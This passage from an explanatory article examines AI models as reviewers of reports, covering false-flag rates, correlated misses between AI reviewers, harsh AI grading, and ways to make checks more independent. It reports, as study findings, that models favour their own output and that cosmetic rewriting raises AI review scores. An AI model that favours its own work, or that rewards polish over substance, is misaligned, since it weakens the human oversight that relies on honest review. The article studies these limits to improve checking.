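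For the battery report, this suggests using an AI reviewer to recalculate the growth rate and a person to ask whether last year's rush for subsidies helps predict next year.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Three-quarters of Li and colleagues' test reports contained an error. To estimate what would happen in ordinary use, they assumed an AI reviewer that catches 75% of faulty reports and wrongly flags 9% of sound ones. If 2% of reports are faulty, it would flag 103 of every 1,000, and only 15 of those would contain an error. If 20% are faulty, about two-thirds of the flags would be right.

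A tool whose flags are wrong six times out of seven could still save a lot of work. A person who checked only the 103 flagged reports would read about a tenth of the total and could find 15 of the 20 faulty ones. Errors would also be seven times as common among the flagged reports as in the full set, which should make them easier to notice if the low-prevalence effect carries over to reading. The 897 unflagged reports would contain five errors, a rate of about 0.6%. That is below the level at which checking stopped being worthwhile in Lijo's illustration, though a hospital would consider an error more serious.

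Reviewers may get used to dismissing flags if most of them are wrong. Better tools can raise the share of correct flags, but so far it remains low. Yi and colleagues describe a system that extracts possible errors from radiology reports and then verifies them in a separate step, which raised the share of correct flags from 6.3% to 15.9%.

Current models can also grade much more harshly than people. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), GPT-6 Sol's marks for 56 student projects averaged 48 points out of 100 lower than the teaching assistants' marks. Claude Opus 5.5's marks averaged 41 points lower, but had a correlation of 0.74 with the teaching assistants' marks. A company could use such marks to decide which reports to read first, but almost every report would fail if the company applied a pass mark meant for human graders.

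### When the writer and the checker share errors

A second reviewer is worth little if it misses the same errors as the first. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of errors that two reviewers miss, and let r be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose a batch of battery reports contains 100 errors, and an AI reviewer finds 80 of them. The table shows what different second reviewers would add.

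| Second reviewer | Errors it finds alone | Correlation (r) | Errors both miss | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, unrelated misses | 80 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Equally good, overlapping misses | 80 | 0.56 | 13 | 7 |
| Weaker, nearly unrelated misses | 60 | 0.07 | 9 | 11 |
| A manager, unrelated misses | 41 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The two correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were unrelated. When one was wrong, any other had roughly a 60% chance of being wrong too.

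The manager's 41% detection rate comes from Wiles and colleagues' experiment. On these numbers, a manager who misses most errors adds slightly more than a second top model. But the table assumes that the manager's misses are independent of the AI reviewer's, and some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If their misses had a correlation of 0.3, the manager would add only about two.

Larger panels of AI reviewers have the same limit. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, a task similar to checking whether a source supports a claim. By the formula that discounts claims clustered in one report, the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If nine equally accurate models had made their errors independently, a unanimous verdict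 would almost certainly have been right. The models are now old. The study also treated the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

An AI reviewer may do even worse on a draft by a similar model, because the two may make the same mistakes. If the writing model wrongly states that an old subsidy is still in force, a reviewer trained on much the same text may not catch the error. Planted errors don't come from the writing model, so tests that use them could overstate how well AI reviewers check AI drafts. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite evidence that models favour their own output.

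AI reviewers with similar training write similar reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviews of the same conference paper resembled each other more than human reviews did. AI scores correlated at 0.49 with other AI scores but only 0.15 with human scores. Rewriting a paper cosmetically, without changing the science, also raised its AI scores. A company that sends out whatever its AI reviewer rates highly may therefore favor polished writing.

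### Making the second check more independent

The easiest precaution is to start the review in a new session, so that the AI reviewer does not see the conversation that produced the draft. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found planted errors better on a second review in a new session than on a second review in the same session. The second review in a new session also seemed to do better than a single review, but that advantage did not recur when the author repeated the experiment. A new session also does not correct errors the model learned in training.

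Gusev and Bernal Neira have one company's model check work by another's. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest this helps less than it seems to. Errors by top models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between top models and much weaker ones with downloadable weights, but weaker models make more errors. On one of two test sets, a panel of 11 strong and weak models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three top models voting alone.

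Ordinary software is a more promising way to catch some errors because it fails in different ways from an AI model. In *PaperAnchor*, a program that recalculated numbers from the raw data caught 11 of the 13 errors that the human checker identified, while an AI reviewer based on Claude Sonnet caught two. The program also flagged 24 correct numbers. It can't judge an argument, but a model's mistaken beliefs don't affect its arithmetic.

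People can concentrate on the claims where two AI reviewers disagree. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested this on AI answers about heart disease. An expert checked 100 claims that one AI reviewer had accepted, without knowing the second reviewer's verdict. Of the claims the second reviewer disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of claims drawn at random. The errors, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute where the guideline has 170, were small but could matter to a patient.

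The percentages are based on only five errors, but they allow a rough estimate of the share of errors this policy would miss. The paper gives an overall error rate of 3.2% among accepted claims. If that figure is an average of the two groups weighted by size, the second AI reviewer disputed about 4% of the accepted claims, and those contained about a third of the errors. Checking them would be a good use of an expert's time. The other two-thirds of the errors would be in claims that both AI reviewers had accepted, so a person would still need to check a random sample of those.
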